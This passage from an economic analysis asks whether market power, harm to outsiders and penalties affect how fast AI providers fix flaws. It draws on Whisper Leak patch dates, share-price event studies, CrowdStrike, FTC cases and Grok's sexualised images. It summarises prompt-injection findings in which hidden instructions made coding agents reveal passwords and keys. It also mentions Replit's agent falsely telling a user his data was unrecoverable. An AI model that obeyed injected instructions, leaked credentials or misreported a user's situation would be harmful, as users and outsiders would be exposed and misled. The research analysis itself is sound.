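| Mistral | 99.9–100% | September |
| xAI | 99.0–99.9% | August |
| OpenAI | 97.1–98.9% | August |
| Microsoft | 76.9–99.9% | October |
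| Alibaba | 99.0–99.1% | None listed |
| DeepSeek | 98.3–99.4% | None listed |
| Groq | 97.6–99.7% | None listed |
| Lambda | 97.7–97.8% | None listed |
| Anthropic | 91.2% | None listed |
| Google | 81.9–84.0% | None listed |
| Amazon | 71.2–77.5% | None listed |

Some providers declined to act, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or don't say which did which.

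Market share doesn't explain when the companies made their fixes. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT then had more than half of the assistant market, made its fix in the same month as xAI, a much smaller competitor. Mistral, also small, followed a month later. All three were faster than Microsoft. The four known fixes took between two and four months, and the Zero Day Initiative's median is between three and four, so none of these companies was unusually slow.

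Exposure explains a little more. Google's and Amazon's services already leaked less, which could be why neither company appears on any list of repairs. But Alibaba, DeepSeek, Groq and Lambda were as exposed as OpenAI, and they range in size from one of China's largest technology companies to a small cloud provider.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is GPT-4o mini, which both OpenAI and Microsoft sell. Microsoft's staff discovered the flaw, but OpenAI protected its users two months before Microsoft did. Microsoft had rated the risk as moderate. Microsoft's business customers may find it harder to leave than OpenAI's do, so the delay is consistent with lock-in. But Microsoft's version of the model was also less exposed, at 93.4% against 98.6% for OpenAI's, and that explains the delay equally well.

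Four dates are too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The researchers' employer also competes with most of the companies they contacted, which may have affected who answered. The providers that ignored the report are the most likely to have weak incentives to fix flaws, but outsiders can't tell whether those providers were large or small.

### Coding agents and email agents

A second shared weakness affected coding agents from three of the largest companies in AI. The security researcher Aonan Guan showed that hidden instructions could make the agents reveal passwords and access keys, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. The products were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three companies paid Guan a bounty, a reward for reporting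 a flaw:

- Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100 in November. It added to the security advice in its documentation.
- GitHub at first dismissed the finding as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026.
- Google paid an amount it has not made public.

None of the three published an advisory or requested an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Security scanners rely on that catalogue, so a company still running an older version might never learn that it was exposed.

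These dates show when each company paid, which may be long before or after it repaired anything, so they don't measure time to patch. The one change at Anthropic that The Next Web describes is a warning, the weakest kind of fix. Anthropic was probably on its way to leading the market for coding agents, and it responded to Guan within about a month. GitHub, which hosts the code that developers would have to move if they left, took longer to accept that there was a problem. Three companies with different market positions then chose to stay quiet.

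Their silence also makes financial sense under the decision rule. If 4% of customers would leave after an advisory and nobody would leave without one, staying quiet cuts a provider's expected loss in the base example from $24 million to zero. Any provider can do this, whether or not its customers are locked in. The companies may also have thought an advisory makes little sense for a weakness they can't remove, a difficulty The Next Web acknowledges.

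In a much larger group of vendors, the best-known ones responded most often. Wu, Nan and colleagues (*Your Mailbox Is Mine*, 2025) reported weaknesses to prompt injection in AI email agents to 67 vendors. Only 22 formally acknowledged the risk, and the reports led to 16 entries in the CVE catalogue. All four of the major frameworks, the toolkits on which other companies build their agents, acknowledged it, compared with 18 of the other 63 vendors (29%). Acknowledging a flaw doesn't mean fixing it, and the vendors that didn't reply may have been too small to have anyone who handles such reports. But if dominance made companies careless, one would expect the leading frameworks to be among those that ignored the report.

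### Many vendors have nowhere to send a report

Smaller vendors are often hard to contact about flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked 264 AI vendors for disclosure policies, which set out how outsiders should report a flaw and what the company will do about it. They found that 36% had no policy and no channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

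Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. Forty-six state clearly which AI problems they want to hear about, and most of these supply models. Another 115, typically makers of AI applications, accept reports but don't mention AI. The other 103, often data-science companies, either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel at all. Piao and colleagues think many AI vendors lack a channel because they are young companies that put growth ahead of security, the pattern Anderson calls "ship it on Tuesday". Model suppliers, the most concentrated layer of the industry, therefore have the clearest policies. Size or public scrutiny may explain this, and a good policy doesn't guarantee a quick repair.

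The policies also determine which failures are counted. Piao and colleagues found prompt injection in scope in 71% of cases, harmful output in 45% and hallucination, in which a model states something false, in only 17%. Replit's agent hallucinated when it wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover his data, and most vendors' policies would not treat this as a reportable flaw. Records of patch times therefore cover attacks far better than a product's own errors, and a provider could neglect those errors for years without appearing slow.

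### Flaws that no vendor can fully fix

Time to patch is a good measure only if a patch ends the problem. Patches for prompt injection usually don't, because a language model can't reliably tell the material it is reading from the instructions it should follow. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. Better filters and stricter instructions reduce successful attacks but don't stop them all.

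How quickly a provider responds to such a flaw is weak evidence of how seriously it takes the problem. One provider might block only the exact example in a researcher's report within a week and close the case. Another might spend six months restricting what its agent can do without the user's approval. The first would have a much shorter time to patch, but the second would probably have made its users safer.

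Whisper Leak was easier to fix, but the fixes were still partial. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a reply to disguise its size. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this lowered the exposure score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably not practical to exploit with current methods. Stronger protections have larger drawbacks. Sending the reply in larger chunks makes text appear less smoothly, and adding decoy traffic doubles or triples the amount of data sent, an expense that grows with every customer. A provider may reasonably stop at adding random text.

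For flaws like these, a fair comparison needs to include both the time until a provider's first useful fix and how much that fix reduces the success of the original attack. Researchers can measure the reduction by repeating the same test on each product after its fix. If one provider removes half the risk in 30 days and another removes nine-tenths in 90 days, which is better depends on the harm done in the meantime.

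### A test that would settle the matter

The clearest test would extend Arora and colleagues' approach to AI providers. Researchers would collect flaws that affect several providers and report each one to all of them on the same day, with the same evidence and deadline. Comparing providers on the same flaw removes most differences in difficulty. *The Attack of the Clones* made a similar comparison for ordinary software, using 80 flaws in code shared by two applications. The patches came out a median of 11 days apart, and the longest gap was 118 days.

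The researchers would record when each provider acted, retest the product, and keep every unanswered report in the data as an open flaw. They would also need to know each provider's market share, how exposed its product was, and how hard it was for its customers to leave. Records of customers switching providers, such as those from OpenRouter and Vercel, could help measure how hard it was to leave.

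The three views predict different results. If lock-in weakens the incentive to fix flaws, providers whose customers cannot easily switch should be slower than providers of the same size whose customers can. If size strengthens the incentive, larger providers should be faster than smaller ones with the same degree of lock-in. If rivalry matters more than either, a provider's speed should depend mostly on what its competitors do. It should fix a flaw faster once a rival has publicly fixed the same one, and delay when a repair would hold up a release.

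Comparing different companies will always leave some doubt, because a slow company may have fewer engineers. Several providers sell the same model in more than one way, which allows a better comparison. Google, for example, sells Gemini both through an API and as part of Workspace, which is much harder for customers to leave. If Google fixes a shared flaw in the API weeks before it does so in Workspace, company size can't explain the delay. Researchers would still have to check that the Workspace fix was no harder to make.

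Such a study would need data on many more flaws than anyone has collected. In Jo's sample, individual patch times typically differed from the average by about 53 days. With that much variation, researchers would need about 110 repairs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20-day difference between locked-in and mobile customers, and about 1,700 for a 5-day difference. Comparing providers on the same flaw would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot. The main obstacle is missing dates, since the companies in Guan's case never published any.

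## What failures cost firms in share price and customers

The decision rule compares the cost of fixing a flaw with what the provider would lose by leaving it alone. Firms rarely publish that loss. For publicly traded companies, researchers can estimate it from the fall in share price after a failure, because investors sell when they think the failure will reduce future profits.

### How an event study works

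A share price moves every day for reasons unrelated to any failure. An event study separates the effect of the news from the rest by predicting what the share would have done without it. The simplest prediction uses the share's usual relationship with the market:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's actual return that day and M is the market's. β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift. Researchers estimate both from an earlier, quiet period.

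In this example, a provider is worth $50 billion, with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. News of a data leak breaks on the second of the three days below.

| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| News | −0.5% | −0.6% | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Day after | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.9% | −0.3% |

The abnormal returns add up to −1.5%, or $750 million. The window starts a day early in case the news leaked.

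A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so the $750 million fall reflects everything investors expect the leak to cost the company: customers who leave, customers who never sign up, refunds, lawsuits, fines and the repair itself, less any insurance. Harm to outsiders counts only if investors expect it to reduce the company's profits through court cases, regulation or damage to its reputation. The fall understates the total cost if investors already expected a leak sooner or later, because they had lowered the price in advance.

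The fall in share price also depends on what investors expect the company to do next. In the base example, a flaw would drive away customers worth $24 million if left unfixed, and the fix costs $10 million. Investors will mark the company down by about $10 million if they expect a prompt fix and by $24 million if they expect neglect. A small fall can therefore mean that the fix is cheap.

Researchers can learn almost nothing from a single company's result, because share prices are so noisy. In one large study of cyberattacks, three-day abnormal returns typically differed from their average by 3.8 percentage points, far more than the 1.5% fall in the example. Researchers therefore average over many incidents, and quadrupling the number of incidents halves the margin of error.

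### What a flaw costs a software vendor

Telang and Wattal's 2007 study is the closest match to the case of AI providers because it covers the companies that made the faulty software, while most later work covers the companies that attackers broke into. They collected 147 announcements of security flaws from 1999 to 2004, using newspapers and industry sources. A vendor lost about 0.6% of its value on average when someone announced a flaw. Telang and Wattal had thought vendors might escape punishment, since software makers had little legal liability and their customers faced switching costs.

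Vendors lost more if they were small, if their market was competitive, if the flaw was severe, or if they had no patch ready when the flaw was announced. The result on competition supports the lock-in view, because investors seem to have expected fewer customers to leave, or less damage to future sales, when customers had fewer alternatives.

The result on size is harder to interpret. Suppose a flaw destroys 5% of the value of one product worth $1 billion. A vendor that sells nothing else loses 5% of its value, while a vendor with ten such products loses 0.5%. Both lose $50 million, so they have the same reason to fix the flaw. A small percentage can also be a lot of money. Microsoft was worth roughly $300 billion in 2004, and 0.6% of that is $1.8 billion, more than almost any patch could cost.

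The finding about patches bears most directly on the decision to fix. The average fall measures what a vendor loses by having had a flaw at all, which it can no longer avoid. Its reward for fixing the flaw is the difference between the fall with a patch and the fall without one. If a vendor worth $10 billion would lose 0.3% with a patch ready and 0.8% without, the patch is worth $50 million. Some of the difference Telang and Wattal found may have other causes, since flaws without a patch are often harder to repair or were published by a researcher who didn't warn the vendor.

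### Two studies of the same eleven years

Research on cyberattacks against companies in general is much larger, but its findings conflict on whether investors react at all. Two recent studies cover American companies from 2012 to 2022. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found a small but statistically significant fall in share prices. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found a larger fall but concluded that it was not significant.

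| | Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | Maréchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 776 | 167, or 126 in the stricter analysis |
| Average abnormal return over three days | −0.30% | −0.78% (stricter analysis) |
| t-value, uncorrected | −2.22 | −2.43 |
| t-value, corrected | Not calculated | −1.03 |

The t-value is the average divided by its standard error. By convention, a result counts as significant when the t-value is above about 2 or below about -2.

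The two averages probably differ because the researchers counted different kinds of incidents. In the larger study, 584 of the 776 attacks hit a company that had already suffered one, and these repeat attacks cost 0.14%. First attacks cost 0.79%, almost exactly the average in the smaller study, where most incidents at the same company were at least two months apart.

The t-values differ because of two corrections. Maréchal and colleagues divided each abnormal return by the share's usual volatility, so that large swings in a few volatile shares would count for less. They also allowed for the tendency of similar companies' shares to move together, which makes 126 incidents less informative than 126 independent ones. The average correlation was only 0.012, but across 48 companies that widens the margin of error by about 25%. The same widening would shrink the larger study's t-value to about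 −1.8, just short of significance.

The second correction may be too severe, because shares that move together distort an average mainly when the incidents happen on the same days, and these incidents were spread over almost nine years. The first correction is harder to dismiss. It removed much of the remaining significance, so a few volatile shares probably account for a large part of the average fall.

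The two results are compatible, because a sample of 126 incidents is too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.3%. Given the variation in the larger study, researchers would need about 1,260 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting it. Together, the results most reasonably suggest that the typical cyberattack costs a listed company between nothing and 1% of its value.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell 0.41% after attacks covered by national or international media, but 0.05% after those covered by minor outlets. This fits the decision rule, in which customers can't leave over a flaw they haven't heard of. Among the widely reported attacks, small companies lost 0.79% and large ones 0.06%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between small and large companies undermines the paper's headline estimate that an attack destroys $619 million over three days.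 That estimate multiplies the average percentage fall by the average company's value, $206 billion, but the large companies that raise this average had almost no fall in share price.

Shares of companies with strong data privacy policies fell about 1.5 percentage points more than shares of companies with weak ones. This fits the idea that reputation works as a bond, since a company known for protecting data has more to lose.

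Of the eleven kinds of incident Maréchal and colleagues tested, data breaches stood out, costing firms about 1.3% of their market value. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, had no significant effect. With eleven tests, one will often look significant by chance, but earlier researchers also found that investors react most to the loss of confidential data, which makes this result more believable. The average data breach cost $1.9 billion in market value and the median $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total.

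### When the failure is the AI's own

Cyberattacks are an imperfect guide to AI agents, which also fail without an attacker. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

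Few of the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues checked cover false statements by a model. If investors' ranking is right, many AI vendors have no channel for reporting the failures that cost most. The ranking also roughly follows who is harmed. An inaccurate answer harms the person who asked for it, whereas unfair treatment often harms someone else, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer bought the software.

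*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger effect. Five American banks and financial companies lost an average of 21% in the short term after AI incidents, while the rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one extreme loss could account for most of that average, since four falls of 5% and one of 85% would also average 21%. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow, so some may already have been in trouble, and companies in trouble fall further on any bad news. An ordinary AI failure at a healthy bank almost certainly costs much less.

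Investors may also mark down companies' shares for the risk of AI failures before any occur. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares the share prices of companies with different ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance performance, in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The lowest-rated fifth fell by 2.9% and the highest-rated fifth rose by about 1%, with the widest gap among companies that used AI most. Scores for privacy and data security mattered most. Stock analysts didn't lower their profit forecasts for the poorly rated companies, but the price of insuring against a crash in their shares rose. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors feared rare disasters and wanted a higher return for bearing the risk.

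Every company in their test shares one event date, so any other difference between well-rated and poorly rated companies in those two weeks could have produced a similar gap. They found the same pattern when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, which makes a coincidence less likely. Their result suggests that investors penalize deployers for weak safeguards, which gives deployers a reason to ask providers for safer agents. It doesn't show that investors penalize providers, because the test excluded technology companies to focus on firms that adopt AI.

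### CrowdStrike

The best-documented failure of a provider that is hard to leave is the outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows on every computer it protects, so a customer that leaves has to replace it machine by machine and retrain its security staff. A faulty update to Falcon crashed millions of computers. Costa (2025) notes in *The Impact of the CrowdStrike Incident in the Stock Market* that the company issued a fix 78 minutes later. The computers had already crashed by then, and airlines delayed more than 42,000 flights around the world on the first day.

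Customers' shares also underperformed. Costa studied 76 listed airlines and found an average abnormal return of −2.0% over the five days around the outage, or −4.5% excluding airlines based in Asia, where CrowdStrike has few customers. Over eleven days, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The outage date was the same for all the airlines, so other news at the time could have contributed. Ryanair, for example, reported a sharp drop in profit on the next trading day, and its shares fell along with those of other European airlines.

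CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11% on the day of the outage and about 13% on the next trading day. The two drops cut its market value by roughly $19 billion, from a little over $80 billion, and the price fell further in early August, when the whole market was weak. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated that the outage directly cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. For a few weeks, CrowdStrike's loss in market value exceeded that estimate.

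They had overestimated how many customers would leave. Gross retention is the share of recurring revenue a company keeps from its existing customers, excluding anything extra they buy. CrowdStrike's fell by less than half a percentage point, to about 97%, in the quarter to October 2024, and the company still reported 97% the following spring (CrowdStrike, 2025). Its shares had regained their old price by late November 2024.

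The cost is easier to see in new business. The table shows the recurring revenue CrowdStrike added each quarter, from new customers and from existing customers buying more, minus the recurring revenue it lost.

| Quarter ending | Recurring revenue added |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | $223 million |
| October 2024 | $153 million |
| April 2025 | $194 million |
| July 2025 | $221 million |
| October 2025 | about $265 million |
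| April 2026 | $256 million |
| July 2026 | $333 million |
| October 2026 | $419 million |

In the first full quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike added $70 million less recurring revenue than a year earlier. The half-point fall in retention accounted for only about $20 million of that. Locked-in customers therefore mostly stayed, but they and potential customers bought less. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that growth had picked up by July 2025, a quarter sooner than the company expected. A year later, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that recurring revenue had grown 25% to $5.84 billion and that retention had improved. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that the chief executive called the latest quarter the best in the company's history. By then the company was worth about $235 billion, nearly three times its value before the outage.

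CrowdStrike's 97% retention rate does not establish that lock-in protected it, because the company also responded to the failure. It fixed the fault within hours, then began releasing updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. It also gave many customers extra products for free. The decision rule depends on how many customers would have left if the flaw had stayed, which nobody observed. A provider can keep its customers after one severe outage if it repairs the fault and compensates them, as CrowdStrike did, but we don't know whether they would have stayed through a second.

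The recovery doesn't prove that the outage cost CrowdStrike nothing, either. Demand for the protection it sells against cyberattacks has grown quickly, partly because companies now need to secure AI agents. The company might have been worth more without the outage.

The lawsuits have probably cost CrowdStrike less than the lost sales. Delta Air Lines, which took days longer than its rivals to recover, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 over losses it put at more than $500 million, about 0.6% of what CrowdStrike was worth before the outage. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already said that its contract capped liability in the single-digit millions. A Georgia judge let most of the suit proceed in May 2025. The US government also investigated Delta but later dropped the matter, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. United Airlines' insurer refused to cover its losses,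 saying that third parties had already compensated the airline in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). If CrowdStrike was one of those third parties, it may have paid more than its contracts required, perhaps to keep a customer.

### Whose losses investors count

CrowdStrike's victims included its customers, who could respond by buying less from it. Many of the people an AI agent harms will not be able to do that to its provider. In 2017 the legal scholar John Armour and the economists Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo showed how much this difference matters, using penalties that British regulators had imposed on financial companies. The regulators announced each case only after finishing their investigation, so investors learned of the offence and the penalty on the same date.

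Armour, Mayer and Polo treated the fall in a company's market value, minus the fine and any compensation, as its reputational loss. On average, this loss was nearly nine times the fine. For example, if a company worth £10 billion lost 2% of its value, or £200 million, and the fine and compensation came to £20 million, its reputational loss would be £180 million.

That effect came entirely from cases in which the company had wronged its customers or investors. Companies that harmed third parties suffered no measurable loss of reputation. This is probably because customers who learn that a bank has cheated other customers expect it to cheat them too, so they leave or deal with it on terms that are worse for the bank. Harm to strangers gives them no such reason to leave, even if they disapprove of it.

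The result for British finance suggests that investors would react to the $25 million of harm to customers in the base example but ignore the $15 million of harm to other people. This is the clearest evidence for the view that harm to outsiders matters more than dominance, because the result holds even where customers can leave freely.

The British pattern may not carry over completely to AI agents, because the British cases involved misconduct, while most agent failures are accidents. Customers may learn something about the product from an accident that hurts strangers. A prompt injection that makes an agent send private mail to an attacker exposes the user's correspondents, but it also shows users that their own mail is at risk. Harm to outsiders will probably go unpunished mostly when it has nothing to do with how well the product serves the customer, as when an agent floods strangers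 with spam on its user's orders.

### What customers do

Direct evidence on customers is thinner than the evidence on share prices, and it generally shows modest losses. In a 2016 survey of American adults by the research organisation RAND, 11% of those told by a company that their data had been breached said they had stopped dealing with that company. That is far above the 1.67% at which the fix in the base example pays for itself. But the survey covers shops and clinics as well as software, and respondents may exaggerate how firmly they reacted.

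Maréchal and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Lending and colleagues, which found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies' sales fell substantially. The companies' shares lagged by 3.5% over the following year, much more than they fell in the first few days. If this is right, short event studies miss part of the cost, perhaps because investors learn only gradually how many customers have left. But year-long measurements are much less reliable because many other things affect a company in that time.

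Customers with the longest history tend to be the most tolerant. Janakiraman and colleagues followed a retailer's customers in 2018, after a breach that affected only one of its sales channels. Customers spent less overall, and many moved to the unaffected channels. Those who had bought the most cut back least. Costa describes a similar pattern in older research on airlines. New passengers were forgiving after a failure, those in the middle of the relationship were the most sensitive, and long-standing passengers stayed largely out of inertia.

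This suggests that many users of AI agents will respond to failures by using the agent for less, for example by disconnecting it from their mail. A company that pays per request then immediately spends less. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays the same until they cancel, so the provider loses no revenue before then and may save on computing costs.

### Reading a small fall at a dominant provider

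If a dominant AI provider's shares barely move after a serious failure, customer lock-in is only one of several possible explanations, and we can't tell them apart from the share price alone.

| Why the fall is small | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Customers can't leave | Renewals hold up although the flaw stays open |
| The repair is cheap | A fix soon after the news |
| Investors expected failures of this kind | Earlier failures cost more than later ones |
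| The product is a small part of the company | The same loss in dollars as at a specialist rival, but a smaller percentage |
| Few customers have heard | Larger falls after failures that the press covers widely |
| The victims are outsiders | Larger falls when the same flaw harms customers |

Only the first and the last two point to underinvestment, and each calls for a different remedy. Making it easier to switch would give a provider more reason to fix failures if its customers can't leave, but not if they haven't heard about the failures.

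Even where d is low, a small percentage fall doesn't show that the provider has little reason to act. A 0.06% fall, the figure for large companies in the widely reported attacks, would take $1.8 billion off the value of a $3 trillion company, enough to pay for many fixes. To judge whether the provider underinvests, one would have to compare that loss with the harm, including harm to outsiders, and event studies don't measure harm.

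When an AI agent fails at a company such as Google or Microsoft, the fall in the share price is too small to detect from a single failure, because agents are one business among many. A failure that reduced an agent's value by $3 billion would lower a $3 trillion company's shares by 0.1%, and such shares commonly move by more than 1% in a day. Researchers could detect the effect only by averaging hundreds of similar failures, and no single provider has had that many on clear dates.

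Large falls in share price at such companies can also mislead. On 8 February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error. Google had not yet released Bard, so the chatbot had no customers to lose. Microsoft had announced its AI-powered search engine the day before, and investors were probably worried that Google might lose its hold on search. A fall caused by that worry gives a company a reason to release products faster as well as a reason to check them.

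An event study needs traded shares, so it can't measure the effect of failures at Replit, or of the failures described so far at OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares of their large investors are a poor substitute, because each investor bears only part of any loss, and that part is small relative to the investor's total value. Once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, their failures will be easier to study than Google's, since AI is nearly all they sell.

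Until then, researchers could apply the method to customers instead of shares. They could use OpenRouter's or Vercel's records to predict a provider's usage from its recent trend and the growth of the whole service, and treat any shortfall after a failure as the abnormal change. This would measure departures directly, without relying on investors' guesses. But usage also changes a lot for other reasons, so a loss of 1% or 2% over a security flaw would be undetectable in a month like Google's July 2026 on Vercel's gateway. Comparing customers who used the faulty feature with customers of the same provider who didn't would remove most of that other variation, because both groups face the same prices and rivals.

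## Whether regulators' penalties change what firms do

Customers and investors seem to care little about harm to outsiders, but a regulator can fine a provider for it. In the decision rule, F is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In "Crime and Punishment" (1968), the economist Gary Becker applied the same reasoning to lawbreaking in general.

### How large a penalty has to be

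In the base example with 1% of customers leaving, the provider loses $6 million by ignoring the flaw and would pay $10 million to fix it. It fixes the flaw only if the expected penalty is above $4 million. A $50 million fine is enough if the provider estimates more than an 8% chance of paying it.

That is enough to secure this one fix, but the provider would still turn down a $30 million fix that prevented $40 million of harm. To make every worthwhile fix pay, the expected penalty has to cover the $34 million gap between the $6 million the provider would lose and the $40 million of harm.

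| Size of fine | Chance needed for the $10 million fix | Chance needed for every worthwhile fix |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 20% | No chance is high enough |
| $50 million | 8% | 68% |
| $200 million | 2% | 17% |
| $1 billion | 0.4% | 3.4% |

A fine deters less when it is delayed. At 10% interest, a $50 million fine due in three years costs the provider $37.6 million in today's money, so the chance of being fined that would justify the $10 million fix rises from 8% to 10.6%.

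The provider also considers only how much the fix would reduce its expected fine. Suppose the failure has already hurt people, so the provider faces a 12% chance of a $50 million fine if it leaves the flaw open and still a 6% chance if it repairs it. The fix then lowers its expected fine by $3 million, which is too little to justify the repair. Punishing past harm gives firms a reason to prevent failures, but a regulator has to treat quick repairs more leniently if it wants firms to fix flaws they already know about.

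### American orders and settlements over personal data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order, usually lasting 20 years, that requires the company to run a security or privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. The company faces fines only if it breaks the order. For a provider with a clean record, F is therefore mostly the cost of complying with an order.

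Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012, without a fine, after the agency accused it of deceiving users about privacy. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. Sixteen months later Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order. It had to set up a privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive had to certify compliance personally. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the new terms too, which the company disputed.

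Twitter also accepted an order, in 2011, after hackers took over accounts. In 2022 it paid $150 million because it had used phone numbers that people gave for account security to target advertising. These cases show that an order doesn't reliably make a large company comply, but they may not be typical, because companies that obey their orders rarely make the news.

The Equifax case is closer to the problem of AI agents, because the people harmed couldn't leave. The credit bureau's customers are the lenders who buy its reports, not the people described in them. In 2017 it failed to install a patch that had been available for two months, and attackers took the records of about 147 million people. In July 2019 it agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million, more than half of it in compensation, to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the states.

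Equifax did spend heavily on repairs, budgeting an extra $1.25 billion for technology and security between 2018 and 2020, roughly twice the settlement. Most of that period had passed before it settled, so the settlement can't have prompted the programme. The prospect of a settlement may have, but so may pressure from angry legislators and from lenders who check their suppliers' security.

### Microsoft after a critical review

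Microsoft made larger changes after a report from a board that had no power to fine it. In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading the email of American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They had obtained a 2016 Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials that gave them access to mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the government created to study major incidents, published its report in April 2024. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate.

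The State Department had noticed the intrusion because it paid for a more expensive plan with fuller activity logs. Customers on cheaper plans lacked those logs. In July 2023, before the board reported, Microsoft agreed to give them more logging at no extra charge. In May 2024, after the report, it expanded a security programme it had begun the previous November, told staff to put security ahead of new features, and tied part of senior executives' pay to progress. That September it said the effort was equivalent to the work of 34,000 full-time engineers. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, a year of that work would cost $6.8 billion, more than Facebook's fine. The count is Microsoft's own and may include work it would have done anyway.

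The board was probably influential because of who read its report. The American government is one of Microsoft's largest customers, and Congress questioned the company's president, Brad Smith, two months after the report. A critical report can raise d among buyers who could not otherwise judge a product's security. But in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

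Senator Ron Wyden thought Microsoft's security improvement was incomplete. In September 2025 he asked the FTC to investigate the company for negligence over a 2024 ransomware attack on the hospital chain Ascension, which exposed the records of 5.6 million people. The attackers had exploited RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still accepted by default. Wyden's staff had raised the problem in July 2024, and that October Microsoft promised an update that would turn RC4 off, but it had not released one eleven months later. Microsoft answered that turning RC4 off at once would break many customers' systems. In December 2025 it announced that it would change the default on existing servers by the middle of 2026.

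Wyden blamed the delay on Microsoft's near-monopoly in business operating systems and pointed out that the company also makes money selling security products. His account and Microsoft's both fit the lock-in argument. Old software that depends on RC4 helps tie customers to Windows and also makes the fix more expensive, so a dominant vendor with decades of such customers can have both a high C and a low d.

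### SolarWinds

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, had less success against SolarWinds. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023, nearly three years after the attack came to light. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 without collecting any money from the company.

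In 2024, four technology companies that the same hackers had reached through SolarWinds' software paid about $7 million in total after the SEC accused them of playing down the damage. The SEC got nothing from its case against SolarWinds, which supplied the faulty product. The law behind both cases requires firms to be honest with investors, so a firm can comply by describing its weak security accurately.

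### Grok's sexualised images

The largest test so far of penalties for an AI provider began with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people could use it to undress others in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of these that showed child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. Most of the victims could not punish X by leaving it.

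Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and gave it four days to respond (Mann 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and announced three days later that X had told it of new measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom 2026).

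X acted within ten days of the first letter, but it isn't clear which pressure led it to act. Besides Ofcom, regulators in Malaysia and Indonesia took action, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), and both countries blocked Grok for a time. Britain's Information Commissioner also opened an inquiry (CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* covers both British cases). The European Commission was unconvinced by X's measures and began a formal investigation on 26 January, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

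The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's case against X was still open after nine months, and Ofcom had not issued provisional findings, according to the October update of its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, it found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, and X fixed this immediately. The Commission's case was also undecided in early December, when Vergnolle wrote.

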